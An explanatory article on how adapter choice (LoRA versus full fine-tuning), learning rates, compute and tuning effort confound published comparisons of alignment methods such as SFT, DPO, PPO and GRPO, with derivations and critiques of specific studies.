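# How adapter choice, compute and tuning distort comparisons of alignment training methods

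## The training methods, and three questions a comparison can answer

A pretrained language model continues text in the style of the documents it learned from. Developers use alignment training methods to make it follow instructions, decline harmful requests or solve problems more reliably. These methods train the model further on examples of good answers, on people's judgements about which of two answers is better, or on scores. Researchers compare them by training copies of one model with each method and measuring the results. Such an experiment supports a conclusion about the methods only if nothing else that matters differed between the runs, and often something else did.

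In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained the small model GPT-2 to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. They tested every combination of training method (SFT or DPO) and trainable weights (all of them, or only a small add-on called LoRA).

| Accuracy on development data (%) | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 89.87 | 90.05 |
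| LoRA | 87.70 | 88.48 |

Switching from SFT to DPO raised accuracy by 0.18 points in one comparison and 0.78 in the other, while switching from LoRA to full fine-tuning raised it by 2.17 and 1.57. If Feng and Yang had compared only SFT using full fine-tuning with DPO using LoRA, SFT would have looked 1.39 points better, even though DPO scored higher whenever both methods were trained the same way, with LoRA or with full fine-tuning.

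### Demonstrations, preferences and rewards

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a response gives π(y|x), the probability that the model answers prompt x with response y. The symbol π comes from reinforcement learning, where the model is called a policy. Every method below changes these probabilities by adjusting the model's weights. The methods differ in the evidence used to determine which responses should become more likely.

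Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example responses. Training lowers the loss −log π(y|x) on each example, which raises the probability of the response y given the prompt x. OpenAI's InstructGPT began with SFT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), hired contractors wrote demonstrations, and the SFT dataset held about 13,000 prompts. SFT requires someone who can write a good answer, but Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues note in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an expert one.

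Those judgements take the form of preference pairs, each with two responses to the same prompt, one chosen (y⁺) and one rejected (y⁻). The InstructGPT labelers ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the pairs are noisy.

A reward model condenses the pairs into a score R(x, y) for any response. Most work assumes the Bradley–Terry model, which ties scores to choices:

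P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻) )

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, the chance that a person prefers y⁺ is 50%. It rises to 73% if y⁺ scores one point higher and 95% if it scores three points higher. The training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the dataset. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change it, a property that DPO relies on.

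With a reward model in hand, the obvious next step is to train the language model towards high scores. Done without restraint this goes badly, because the reward model is accurate only near the kind of response it learned from, and the language model can drift into odd text that happens to score well. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

maximize E[ R(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

E is an average over prompts x from a dataset and responses y sampled from the model being trained. π₀ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting point, usually the SFT model. KL(π ‖ π₀), the KL divergence, is the average of log( π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) ) over the trained model's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as they diverge. β sets how strongly that divergence is penalized. When the reward comes from a reliable check, such as whether a mathematical answer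 is correct, developers often reduce the penalty or drop it, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 3* of a course on post-training.

### PPO and GRPO

PPO (proximal policy optimization) pursues this objective by trial and error. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for simulated robots and Atari games, and language model developers later adopted it. In each round, the current model samples responses, called rollouts, to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores each response, and the training code subtracts the KL penalty token by token. Another network, the value model, predicts how much reward to expect from each point in the response. The advantage, A, is the reward received minus the reward predicted. Training then makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

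The "proximal" part is a limit on how far one batch can push. Let ρ be a token's probability under the model as it now stands, divided by its probability when the model sampled it. PPO maximizes the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε) · A )

where clip holds ρ inside the stated range. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage earns no further credit once its probability has risen by 20%. This limit works against the model of a moment ago, and the KL penalty against the frozen π₀. Lambert warns students against mixing the two up.

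The value model is expensive. It is typically about as large as the model under training, and it has a hard task, since the reward usually arrives only at the last token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization) to do without it. The model samples a group of responses to the same prompt, and the group supplies the yardstick:

Aᵢ = ( Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards ) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

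Suppose four answers to a maths problem earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. The mean of a small group is a rough baseline, and GRPO runs tend to use many more rollouts per prompt than PPO runs, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025); the DeepSeekMath team sampled 64. GRPO also moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss. So a paper that swaps PPO for GRPO has probably changed at least the source of the baseline, the place of the KL penalty and the number of rollouts per prompt.

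### How DPO follows from the same objective

PPO and GRPO are online methods, which means they learn from responses that the model has just sampled. DPO (direct preference optimization) is offline. It needs the preference pairs and the reference model, but no separate reward model or rollouts. Rafailov and colleagues derived its loss from the objective above as follows.

Fix a prompt x. The objective is then the average, over responses y from π, of R(x, y) − β log( π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) ). Consider this candidate for the best possible model:

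π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

It takes the reference model and multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y|x) · e^(R(x, y)/β) over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

R(x, y) = β log( π\*(y|x)/π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

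Substituting this expression for R into the objective cancels the π₀ terms and leaves β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π\*). Training cannot affect Z(x), and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match. The objective is therefore highest exactly when π equals the candidate, π\*.

Nobody can compute Z(x), since it runs over every text the model could produce. But Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same in both, so it drops out of the subtraction. Replacing π\* with the model under training, and taking the negative log-probability of the observed preferences as before, gives the DPO loss:

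L(π) = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ) ) ]

E is now an average over the pairs in the dataset. The loss is the same as the reward model's, with β log(π/π₀) in place of the score. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, and it is larger for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

Suppose training has doubled the probability of the chosen response relative to the reference model and halved that of the rejected one, so the ratio between them has grown fourfold. With β = 1, the formula turns this into an 80% predicted preference for the chosen response. With β = 0.1 it gives only 53%, and the ratio would have to grow about a million-fold (4¹⁰) to reach 80%. A smaller β therefore lets the model move further from π₀. The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, and Lambert points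 out in *Lecture 6* that the chosen response can itself become less likely, provided the rejected one falls faster.

Papers do not always use "DPO" to mean the same formula. Feng and Yang print a loss without π₀, which amounts to assuming a reference model that assigns both responses the same probability.

DPO and PPO are guaranteed to reach the same solution only under certain conditions, though the derivation has led some readers to treat them as equivalent. One condition is that the language model can represent any distribution over responses, including π\*. A real network cannot, because it has a finite number of weights. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that DPO then learns an approximation to the true reward that may be unreliable. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) finds that training through a reward model can do better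 when the language model is too limited to represent the best policy, and that DPO can do better when the reward model is too limited to represent the true reward.

The other condition concerns the data. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) construct a case with three possible responses, the third of which the reference model never gives. The only preference pair ranks the first response above the second. A model that gives the first response 10% of the time, the second never and the third 90% of the time minimizes the DPO loss, because the pair doesn't include the third response. PPO's KL penalty rules that model out. This toy case shows that the two methods can produce different models even when both reach their optimum, so it makes sense to compare them by experiment.

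### What a run may change, and by how much

The formulas above are silent on which weights training may alter. Full fine-tuning alters all of them. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), from the paper *LoRA* (2021), freezes them and learns a correction. For a weight matrix W₀ of the pretrained model, the model uses

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is a small number the experimenter picks, and α is a constant that scales the correction. A starts at random values and B at zero, so BA starts at zero and training begins from exactly the pretrained model. For a square matrix of width 768, the width of GPT-2's layers, full fine-tuning trains 589,824 numbers, and LoRA with r = 8 trains 12,288, about 2% as many. Researchers call the choice of which weights to train, and in what form, the parameterization.

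SFT, PPO, DPO and GRPO all work with or without LoRA. But LoRA narrows the range of models that training can reach, and DPO and PPO respond differently when the model is too limited, so using LoRA could in principle favour one of them.

Every run also has a learning rate, a multiplier that sets how far the weights move at each update. The model stays half-trained if the rate is too low and is damaged if it is too high. Suitable values differ considerably between methods. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) used a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁶ for the SFT stage and searched rates six to twenty times lower for the preference stage that followed. When LoRA is trained with Adam, the usual optimizer, changing α has roughly the same effect as changing the learning rate.

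The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the order of the data and the starting values of A. Repeating a run with new seeds shows how much the score varies by chance. Feng and Yang ran each full fine-tuning setting once, so they treat the small gaps between those settings as descriptive.

All of this can differ between the arms of a comparison, where an arm is the set of runs for one method. A confound is anything other than the factor under test that differs between the arms and could itself produce the result. In the two-cell comparison imagined at the start, with SFT on all the weights against DPO through LoRA, the factor under test is the method and the confound is the parameterization, whose effect there is large enough to reverse the ranking. Differences between seeds add noise to both arms without favouring either, so more runs will average them out but won't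 remove a confound.

### Three questions with three answers

Whether a difference between arms counts as a confound depends on what the comparison is meant to find out. "Which method is better?" can mean at least three things:

1. Which method scores higher when both run at identical settings?
2. Which scores higher when each runs at its own best settings?
3. Which scores higher for a given cost?

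Papers tend to confuse these three questions, with an experiment that answers one and an abstract that answers another. The invented scores below show how much the result of a comparison can depend on which question is asked. One run of method A takes 20 GPU-hours, one run of B takes 40, and one run of C takes 5.

| Method | One run at shared settings | Best of eight settings | Best for 20 GPU-hours in all |
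|---|---|---|---|
| A | **70** | 71 | 70 |
| B | 66 | **76** | 61 |
| C | 64 | 73 | **72** |

Method A scores highest when all three methods use the same settings, because those settings happen to suit it. Tuning raises its score by only one point. Method B can reach the highest score of the three, but 20 GPU-hours is only enough for half a run. Four runs of method C, each with different settings, take as much compute as one run of A, and the best of the four beats A. Three papers could report these numbers honestly and each recommend a different method.

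Identical settings are fair for some purposes. If two versions of a loss differ by one term and respond to their settings in the same way, holding everything else fixed isolates the effect of that term. Identical settings also suit a reader who will never tune anything and wants to know how well the defaults work. When methods work differently, the result depends mostly on which method the shared settings came from. A learning rate shared by SFT and DPO would very likely be a poor choice for one of them. Some settings can't be matched at all, as DPO has no equivalent of GRPO's rollouts per prompt. Gorbatovski and colleagues had to add a β to two methods that lacked one before they could search the same settings for every method in their study.

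In the paper that introduced PPO, which method wins depends on the settings compared. Schulman and colleagues tested clipping and a self-adjusting KL penalty on seven simulated robot tasks, with three settings of each. They scaled the results so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result on each task scores 1. Clipping won with 0.82 at ε = 0.2, while the penalty's best score was 0.74. But clipping scored 0.70 at ε = 0.3, so an experimenter who tested clipping only at that setting, and the penalty at its best setting, would have reported that the penalty won.

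Tuning each method separately comes closer to testing what people usually mean by a better method. But each method's best score is only the best one found, which depends on how long the researchers searched. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each method, many reported advantages over DPO disappeared.

Anyone with a fixed compute budget needs to know how much training each method requires, and taking this into account can also reverse a ranking. Schulman and colleagues compared three algorithms on 49 Atari games and counted how many games each one won. By average reward over the whole of training, which favours fast learners, PPO won 30 games and ACER won 18. By average reward over the last 100 episodes of the same runs, ACER won 28 and PPO won 19. Someone who had to stop training early would have had good reason to choose PPO, but would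 have leaned towards ACER if they could train to the end.

Four confounds are common in published comparisons. The parameterization differs when one arm trains every weight and another trains only a LoRA adapter. Compute differs when one arm gets more passes over the data, more rollouts or the help of extra models, so some of its lead comes from the extra compute. Tuning effort differs when researchers search many settings for their new method but copy the rival method's settings from an older paper. The baseline is weak when researchers run the rival method with a weak reward model or without implementation details that its specialists consider essential. Xu and colleagues argue that this happened to PPO in academic benchmarks.

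## How training an adapter differs from training the whole model

Replacing full fine-tuning with LoRA changes how far each update moves the model, how much the model can learn, which of its parts can change and perhaps how far it drifts from the reference model. Any of these could help one training method more than another, even when hardware forces the choice. For example, *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (2026) is a GRPO study run within 48GB of GPU memory, where full fine-tuning did not fit. Papers often give the choice one line in an appendix, as if it were only a matter of hardware.

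### How far one update moves the model

LoRA writes a weight matrix as W₀ + (α/r) · BA, where B starts at zero. To see how this affects the size of an update, take one matrix and one training token. Let h be the k numbers that enter the matrix and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the d numbers that leave it. The gradient for the weights is g hᵀ. Adam's first update moves each trainable number by about the learning rate, η, in the direction that lowers the loss, almost regardless of the gradient's size.

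Under full fine-tuning the weights therefore change by −η · sign(g) sign(h)ᵀ, where sign replaces each entry with +1 or −1. Feeding h through the matrix again gives the change in its output:

−η · sign(g) · Σⱼ |hⱼ|

The sum has k terms, so if the entries of h are around 1 in size, each output moves by about ηk.

Under LoRA the gradient for A is (α/r) · Bᵀg hᵀ, which is zero because B is zero. Only B moves, by −η · sign(g) sign(Ah)ᵀ, and the output changes by

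−η · sign(g) · (α/r) · Σᵢ |aᵢ·h|

where aᵢ is the i-th row of A. This sum has r terms, none of them negative, and each is around 1 if the starting values of A have variance 1/k. The sum is then about r, which cancels the r in α/r, and each output moves by about ηα. With k = 4096 and α = 32, one learning rate moves the outputs roughly 128 times as far under full fine-tuning as under LoRA.

Over a whole run the gap is smaller. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study from the AI company Thinking Machines, swept learning rates on 14 Llama and Qwen models and found that the best rate for LoRA was 9.8 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, regardless of the model's width. The ratio should depend on width according to a first-step calculation, and Thinking Machines has no adequate explanation for the constant factor of about ten. Part of the explanation may be that in later steps, as B grows, changes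 to A start to affect the output and the effective step gets larger. Consistent with this, the best multiplier seems to be higher, around 15, in runs of under about 100 steps. A learning rate tuned for full fine-tuning is therefore about a tenth of the best rate for an adapter.

The effect of changing the rank depends on how the experimenter scales BA. The table below compares rank 8 with rank 256. The middle column follows from the derivation above. The last column applies a rule from *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026), which also analyses the later steps, when A and B both change.

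| Scaling of BA | First step at rank 256 | Best learning rate at rank 256 |
|---|---|---|
| α/r, α fixed | same as at rank 8 | same as at rank 8 |
| α/√r, α fixed | 5.7 times larger | 2.4 times lower |
| α/r, with α = 2r | 32 times larger | 5.7 times lower |

The bottom row shows a common convention, which cancels the division by r. A paper that follows this convention and compares ranks at one learning rate also compares step sizes.

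Kalajdzievski (2023) argues for α/√r in *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA*. He proved that under α/r the gradients shrink as the rank grows, then trained Llama 2 on 20,000 instruction examples at ranks from 4 to 2048, all at one learning rate. With α/r the final loss was about the same at every rank, but with α/√r it fell as the rank rose. Kalajdzievski suspects that the α/r rule is why the original LoRA paper concluded that very low ranks suffice.

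That paper also treated tuning α as roughly the same as tuning the learning rate, which holds for the first step but not afterwards. One update changes the adapter by

(α/r) · (B·ΔA + ΔB·A) + (α/r) · ΔB·ΔA

Since ΔA and ΔB are each proportional to η, the first part grows with αη and the last with αη². Doubling α therefore doubles both parts, while doubling η doubles the first but quadruples the last, which need not point in a direction that lowers the loss. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) builds on this difference. In its SFT runs on Llama models, raising α lowered the best loss and brought the best learning rate down towards that of full fine-tuning, so the paper treats the tenfold gap as a symptom of setting α too low. Thinking Machines used one of the same datasets and could not improve on α = 32. This disagreement is unresolved, but either way, readers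 can infer little about the step from a learning rate reported without α.

Alignment runs are also sensitive to α, the adapter's scaling factor. In *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) trained LLaMA 7B with PPO through a rank-8 adapter. With α = 64, PPO raised the win rate against an OpenAI model from 37% to 47.5%. Leaving α at the LoRA library's default of 1 made the final win rate about six points lower, a loss of more than half the gain.

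### How much an adapter can hold

For a matrix with d rows and k columns, full fine-tuning trains d × k numbers and LoRA at rank r trains r × (d + k). With d = k = 4096, a typical width for a model of seven or eight billion weights, full fine-tuning trains about 16.8 million numbers per matrix and LoRA trains 8,192 × r.

| Training | Trainable numbers | Share of the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 65,536 | 0.4% |
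| LoRA, rank 64 | 524,288 | 3.1% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 2,097,152 | 12.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 16,777,216 | 100% |

An adapter has as many trainable parameters as the full matrix at rank dk/(d + k), which is 2048 here. Ma (2026), in *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity*, points out that an adapter of this rank still can't express every change that full fine-tuning can make, which for this matrix takes rank 4096.

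*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) measured the changes that full fine-tuning made to Llama-2-7B on code and maths, and found ranks 10 to 100 times higher than a typical adapter's. This doesn't show that the training needed such high ranks, because full fine-tuning doesn't limit rank and a lower-rank change might have worked as well.

Thinking Machines compares the number of bits that training supplies with the number an adapter can store. In reinforcement learning methods such as PPO or GRPO, each response earns one reward, which carries at most one bit if it only marks the response right or wrong. A run on 10,000 maths problems with 32 responses each therefore supplies at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on every matrix of Llama-3.1-8B has about three million trainable numbers. At two bits per number, an estimate Thinking Machines takes from earlier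 work, it could store about six million bits, which is ample. SFT supplies something like one bit per token, so a dataset of 100,000 responses of 500 tokens could hold 50 million bits, about eight times what the adapter could store. These are upper limits, since a model can learn to follow instructions without memorizing its examples. Still, by this estimate, a low rank should limit SFT well before it limits reinforcement learning.

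The count's implications for DPO are less clear. The label on a preference pair provides at most one bit of information, which would put DPO close to PPO. But the responses usually come from outside the model, as in SFT, and their text also provides information.

### Which matrices get an adapter

Current language models use the transformer architecture. Each transformer layer has attention matrices, which combine information from different tokens, and a larger feed-forward block (MLP), which processes each token separately. The original LoRA paper adapted only the attention matrices, and many later papers did the same.

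Applying an adapter only to the attention layers hurts performance, and the number of parameters doesn't explain why. On Llama-3.1-8B, Thinking Machines compared a rank-256 adapter on attention (0.25 billion trainable parameters) with a rank-128 adapter on the MLPs (0.24 billion). The MLP adapter did clearly better, and adding attention to it did not improve it further. The pattern also appeared in reinforcement learning on maths problems.

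Published alignment runs differ in where they place the adapter. Sun and colleagues put their PPO adapter on attention alone, as do the PPO runs in *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026). The DPO runs in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) adapt all seven matrices in each layer. Comparing PPO results from one such paper with DPO results from another would therefore compare adapter placements as well as training methods, even though both use LoRA.

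### Whether low rank keeps the model close to its starting point

PPO and DPO use β to keep the model near the reference model. An adapter may also limit drift, because it can change each matrix in only a few directions. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) lists LoRA, small learning rates and early stopping as implicit controls on drift during SFT. If that is right, DPO with β = 0.1 constrains the model more when training an adapter than when training all the weights.

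The adapter's formula does not guarantee that the model stays close to its starting point. Rank limits how many directions a weight matrix can move in, but not how far it can move. Multiplying B by 100, for example, makes the change BA 100 times larger and leaves its rank the same. The claim that adapters keep a model closer to its starting point therefore depends on experiments, and most of these measure forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had before training, instead of KL divergence. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, reliably predicts how much a model forgets.

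LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning, and not only because it learns less. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) trained the language model RoBERTa on six classification tasks until both methods reached equivalent accuracy, and full fine-tuning forgot more on all six. They also found combinations of α and learning rate at which LoRA forgot more, again with nearly identical task accuracy. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested a model that links images and text. After training on satellite images, the fully trained model kept 41% of its earlier accuracy on a general image test and the LoRA model kept 86%, at similar accuracy on the new task. But the share that full fine-tuning kept ranged from 55% down to 4% depending on the learning rate. A comparison with badly chosen learning rates could therefore make either method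 appear to forget less.

Other results are less favourable to LoRA. In one setting of *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026), full fine-tuning kept higher accuracy than LoRA on tasks outside its training, though the authors warn against treating this as a general ordering. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports a substantial loss of earlier abilities under plain LoRA and a recovery of about four points with an added penalty. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with DPO through an adapter was losing to its reference model by the second pass over the data, as judged by GPT-4, despite the combined constraints of low rank and β.

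Sun and colleagues came closest to testing whether an adapter can replace the KL penalty. When they removed the penalty from PPO with LoRA, the win rate went from 47.5% to 48.2%. But by step 180 the true KL divergence had grown to about six times its value under the standard penalty, so the adapter had not kept the model close to its starting point. At most, it had kept the drift from doing harm. Sun and colleagues lacked the resources to run the same test with full fine-tuning, so they present LoRA's restraining effect as a hypothesis.

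### Why the effects can differ between methods

PPO can hold four models in memory: the model being trained, the value model, the reward model and the reference model. DPO needs two and SFT needs one. Sun and colleagues used LoRA to reduce the number of large GPUs needed for PPO from eight to two. In the same setup, full fine-tuning with SFT takes four. A group with four such GPUs could therefore train every weight with SFT but would have to use an adapter for PPO, so its comparison would change both the method and the parameterization.

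An adapter also removes the need for a separate copy of the reference model, because switching the adapter off recovers π₀ from the original weights. This works only if the frozen weights are the intended reference. If SFT trained the adapter and DPO continues training it, switching it off returns the pretrained model from before SFT, and β then controls how far the policy moves from that model instead of from the SFT model. Merging the SFT adapter into the weights before DPO starts avoids the problem.

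In PPO, training only an adapter can limit the value model as well as the policy. The medical-explanation study uses one shared network and one set of adapters for both, so a limit on what the adapters can learn affects both the reward predictions and the responses. DPO and GRPO avoid the effect on reward predictions because they have no value model.

A poorly chosen learning rate probably harms reinforcement learning more than SFT. Chen and colleagues found that too low a rate only slows SFT down, while in their GRPO runs, rates that were too low or too high substantially reduced the final reward. However, Thinking Machines found that in reinforcement learning, a wider range of rates works well for LoRA than for full fine-tuning, so the exact rate may matter less with an adapter once it is roughly right.

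If adapters limit how far a model moves from its starting point, the effect should matter most for methods that have no other limit. *RL's Razor* finds that online reinforcement learning already favours solutions with low KL divergence because it trains on the model's own responses, so PPO and GRPO may gain little from this effect. SimPO and ORPO might gain the most. Both learn from preference pairs without a reference model. SimPO scores a response by its average log-probability per token, and ORPO adds a preference term to the SFT loss. Neither loss ties the model to its starting point, so an adapter could limit its movement as β does in DPO. Testing this hypothesis would require training with SimPO or ORPO and with DPO, each with and without an adapter.

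### Interactions, and why one row cannot show them

Method and parameterization interact when the difference between two methods depends on which weights the experimenter trains. For methods X and Y,

interaction = (Y − X with full fine-tuning) − (Y − X with LoRA)

where X and Y stand for the methods' scores. If the interaction is zero, LoRA costs both methods the same amount, and a comparison made entirely with LoRA gives the right difference for full fine-tuning too. The invented scores below show what can happen otherwise.

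| | X | Y | Y − X |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 60 | 63 | +3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 68 | 65 | −3 |

The interaction is −6, and the better method depends on the row. A paper that included only the LoRA row would report that Y wins by three points. It would report the same result if the scores under full fine-tuning were 65 and 68, where Y also wins by three and the interaction is zero. More seeds or a better test set would make the +3 more certain, but telling these two cases apart requires the full fine-tuning scores.

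Feng and Yang ran SFT and DPO with both an adapter and full fine-tuning. Their scores give an interaction of −0.60 points, but each full fine-tuning score comes from a single run. Thinking Machines provides stronger evidence that interactions occur. In its experiments, rank 1 matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, while low ranks fell behind in SFT. The reinforcement learning and SFT experiments used different data and measures, so they show that the performance lost at low rank depends on the training method, but not how large the interaction is. *SRPO* (2026), which introduces a training method for long reasoning tasks, infers an interaction from weaker evidence. It reports that LoRA reached 97.8% of full fine-tuning's accuracy, and contrasts this with a 13% shortfall for SFT taken from another group's work. Differences in models and data may explain some of that contrast.

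In a full two-by-two design, measuring the interaction as precisely as a difference within one row takes twice as many runs per cell and four times as many in all, because the interaction combines the noise of four cells. Each cell also needs its own learning rate, or differences between cells may only reflect how well the shared rate suited each one. As a further control, Ma trains the same matrices with and without the low-rank restriction and pairs the runs by seed. Without this control, a comparison of attention-only LoRA with full fine-tuning mixes the effect of low rank with the effect of leaving the MLPs untrained.

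## What adapter choice has done to reported results

Published comparisons of LoRA with full fine-tuning disagree. Some find full fine-tuning two to four points ahead, some find a tie, and a few find an adapter ahead. The runs they compared usually differed in more than which weights were trained, and the choice of learning rate alone could explain much of the disagreement.

### Full fine-tuning's lead and the learning rate

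Feng and Yang trained GPT-2 on 283,011 question pairs and scored it on 40,430 others. Before turning to DPO, they compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at three ranks, using SFT for three passes over the data.

| Training | Multiplier α/r | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | – | 89.24 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 4 | 85.67 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 2 | 86.34 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 1 | 85.15 |

Rank 16 did worst despite having the most trainable weights of the three adapters. Feng and Yang suggest that it had too many weights for the number of updates it got. But α stayed at 16 throughout, so the multiplier α/r fell from 4 to 1 as the rank rose. Under this rule, the first update is the same size at every rank, but Kalajdzievski found that the rule can cancel the benefit of extra rank later in training. That would explain why rank 16 did no better than rank 4, though not why it did half a point worse.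 Each setting had only one run, so the half-point gap may be due to chance.

Full fine-tuning's lead of three to four points is also hard to interpret, because Feng and Yang tuned neither learning rate. They used 5 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning and four times that, 2 × 10⁻⁴, for LoRA. Thinking Machines found that LoRA needs about ten times the full fine-tuning rate, so LoRA may have been learning too slowly. The longer runs fit this explanation. With more training, LoRA at rank 8 rose from 86.34% to 87.70% and full fine-tuning from 89.24% to 89.87%, which narrowed the gap from 2.9 points to 2.2.

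LoRA may have been at a disadvantage in the DPO runs too, where it scored 88.48% against 90.05% for full fine-tuning. Feng and Yang chose DPO's learning rate and β on the fully fine-tuned model, then used the same values in their later DPO runs. That learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁶, was the lowest of the three they tried, and adapters normally need a higher one. "DPO" in these results means SFT followed by DPO. DPO alone, with full fine-tuning, reached 89.46%, slightly below SFT.

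The SFT and DPO losses are nearly the same on this task. The model chooses between two labels, and if d is its score for the correct label minus its score for the wrong one, the SFT loss is −log σ(d). The DPO loss that Feng and Yang print has no reference model, and for two labels it reduces to −log σ(βd), with β = 0.2. If their code follows the printed formula, the DPO stage was a second round of SFT with d rescaled. They conclude that the choice between full fine-tuning and LoRA matters more than the choice between SFT and DPO, but their experiment hardly varied the training method.

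*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026), a better-controlled study, found a similar lead for full fine-tuning and then eliminated it. The study trained a 400-million-weight encoder, a model that reads text without writing any, to label prompts as safe or unsafe. It used 29,095 training prompts and 15 seeds per arm. At the usual learning rates, 2 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning and 2 × 10⁻⁴ for LoRA, full fine-tuning scored 84.63% and LoRA 82.57%, a lead of 2.06 points. Ten of the 15 LoRA runs scored below the worst full fine-tuning run, so a few unlucky seeds do not explain the gap.

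The team then tried six learning rates for each arm, with five seeds per rate, and scored the models on separate validation data.

| Learning rate, relative to the customary one | LoRA (%) | Full fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One eighth to one half | 86.3–86.9 | 85.9–86.8 |
| Customary | 83.6 | about 86.6 |
| Five times | 68.0 | 83.2 |

LoRA and full fine-tuning both did best at a quarter of their usual learning rates. The tenfold ratio between the rates was therefore right, but both rates were too high, which lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2. Alderete and colleagues repeated the original comparison at the better rates, again with 15 seeds per method. LoRA scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%, a lead of 0.37 points for LoRA. The two methods were equivalent under a test whose two-point margin the team had set in advance.

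Feng and Yang also trained LoRA at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, but with a much smaller step. Alderete and colleagues scaled BA by α/√r, which is 16 when α = 64 and the rank is 16. With that multiplier, the first-step calculation from the previous section gives a first update 16 times as large as Feng and Yang's. Full fine-tuning looked better than it should have in both comparisons, because Feng and Yang's adapter was probably learning too slowly and Alderete and colleagues' was clearly moving too fast.

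The equivalence result covers one small encoder, tested on prompts similar to those it trained on. At the customary learning rates, full fine-tuning led by more on synthetic jailbreak prompts, 69.6% to 63.8%. Alderete and colleagues also trained a decoder, a text-generating model like GPT-2, but did not run the same learning-rate search for it. Full fine-tuning led on the decoder by 2.75 points when an added classification layer gave the verdict and by 2.65 points when the model wrote the verdict as a word.

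Training the decoder to write a one-sentence reason after its verdict raised LoRA's accuracy by 4.0 points and closed the gap with full fine-tuning, with LoRA at 82.7% and full fine-tuning at 82.6%. Because the reason comes after the verdict, it can't influence the verdict at test time. Training it to write a fixed sentence of similar length brought no gain. LoRA's deficit can therefore depend on what the model learns to write, which differs between alignment methods. The size of this effect is less clear, because LoRA without reasons scored 1.67 points higher when retrained at half the learning rate.

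### PPO with an adapter against a published checkpoint

In a much-cited comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning in PPO, Sun and colleagues trained only the LoRA model. For full fine-tuning, they used the PPO checkpoint that the AlpacaFarm project had released and scored it themselves. The LoRA model's win rate was 47.5%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint. They matched the form of the KL penalty and the batch size, but the LoRA model trained for 100 steps and the released model for the equivalent of 40.

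The AlpacaFarm team chose its checkpoint by simulated win rate and found that performance peaked after 20 to 80 steps, equivalent to 40 to 160 of Sun and colleagues' steps. With LoRA, the win rate kept rising until about step 100. Each model was therefore trained for roughly as long as its developers found useful. This is a reasonable way to compare best results, but it does not show how either model would have performed with the other's amount of training.

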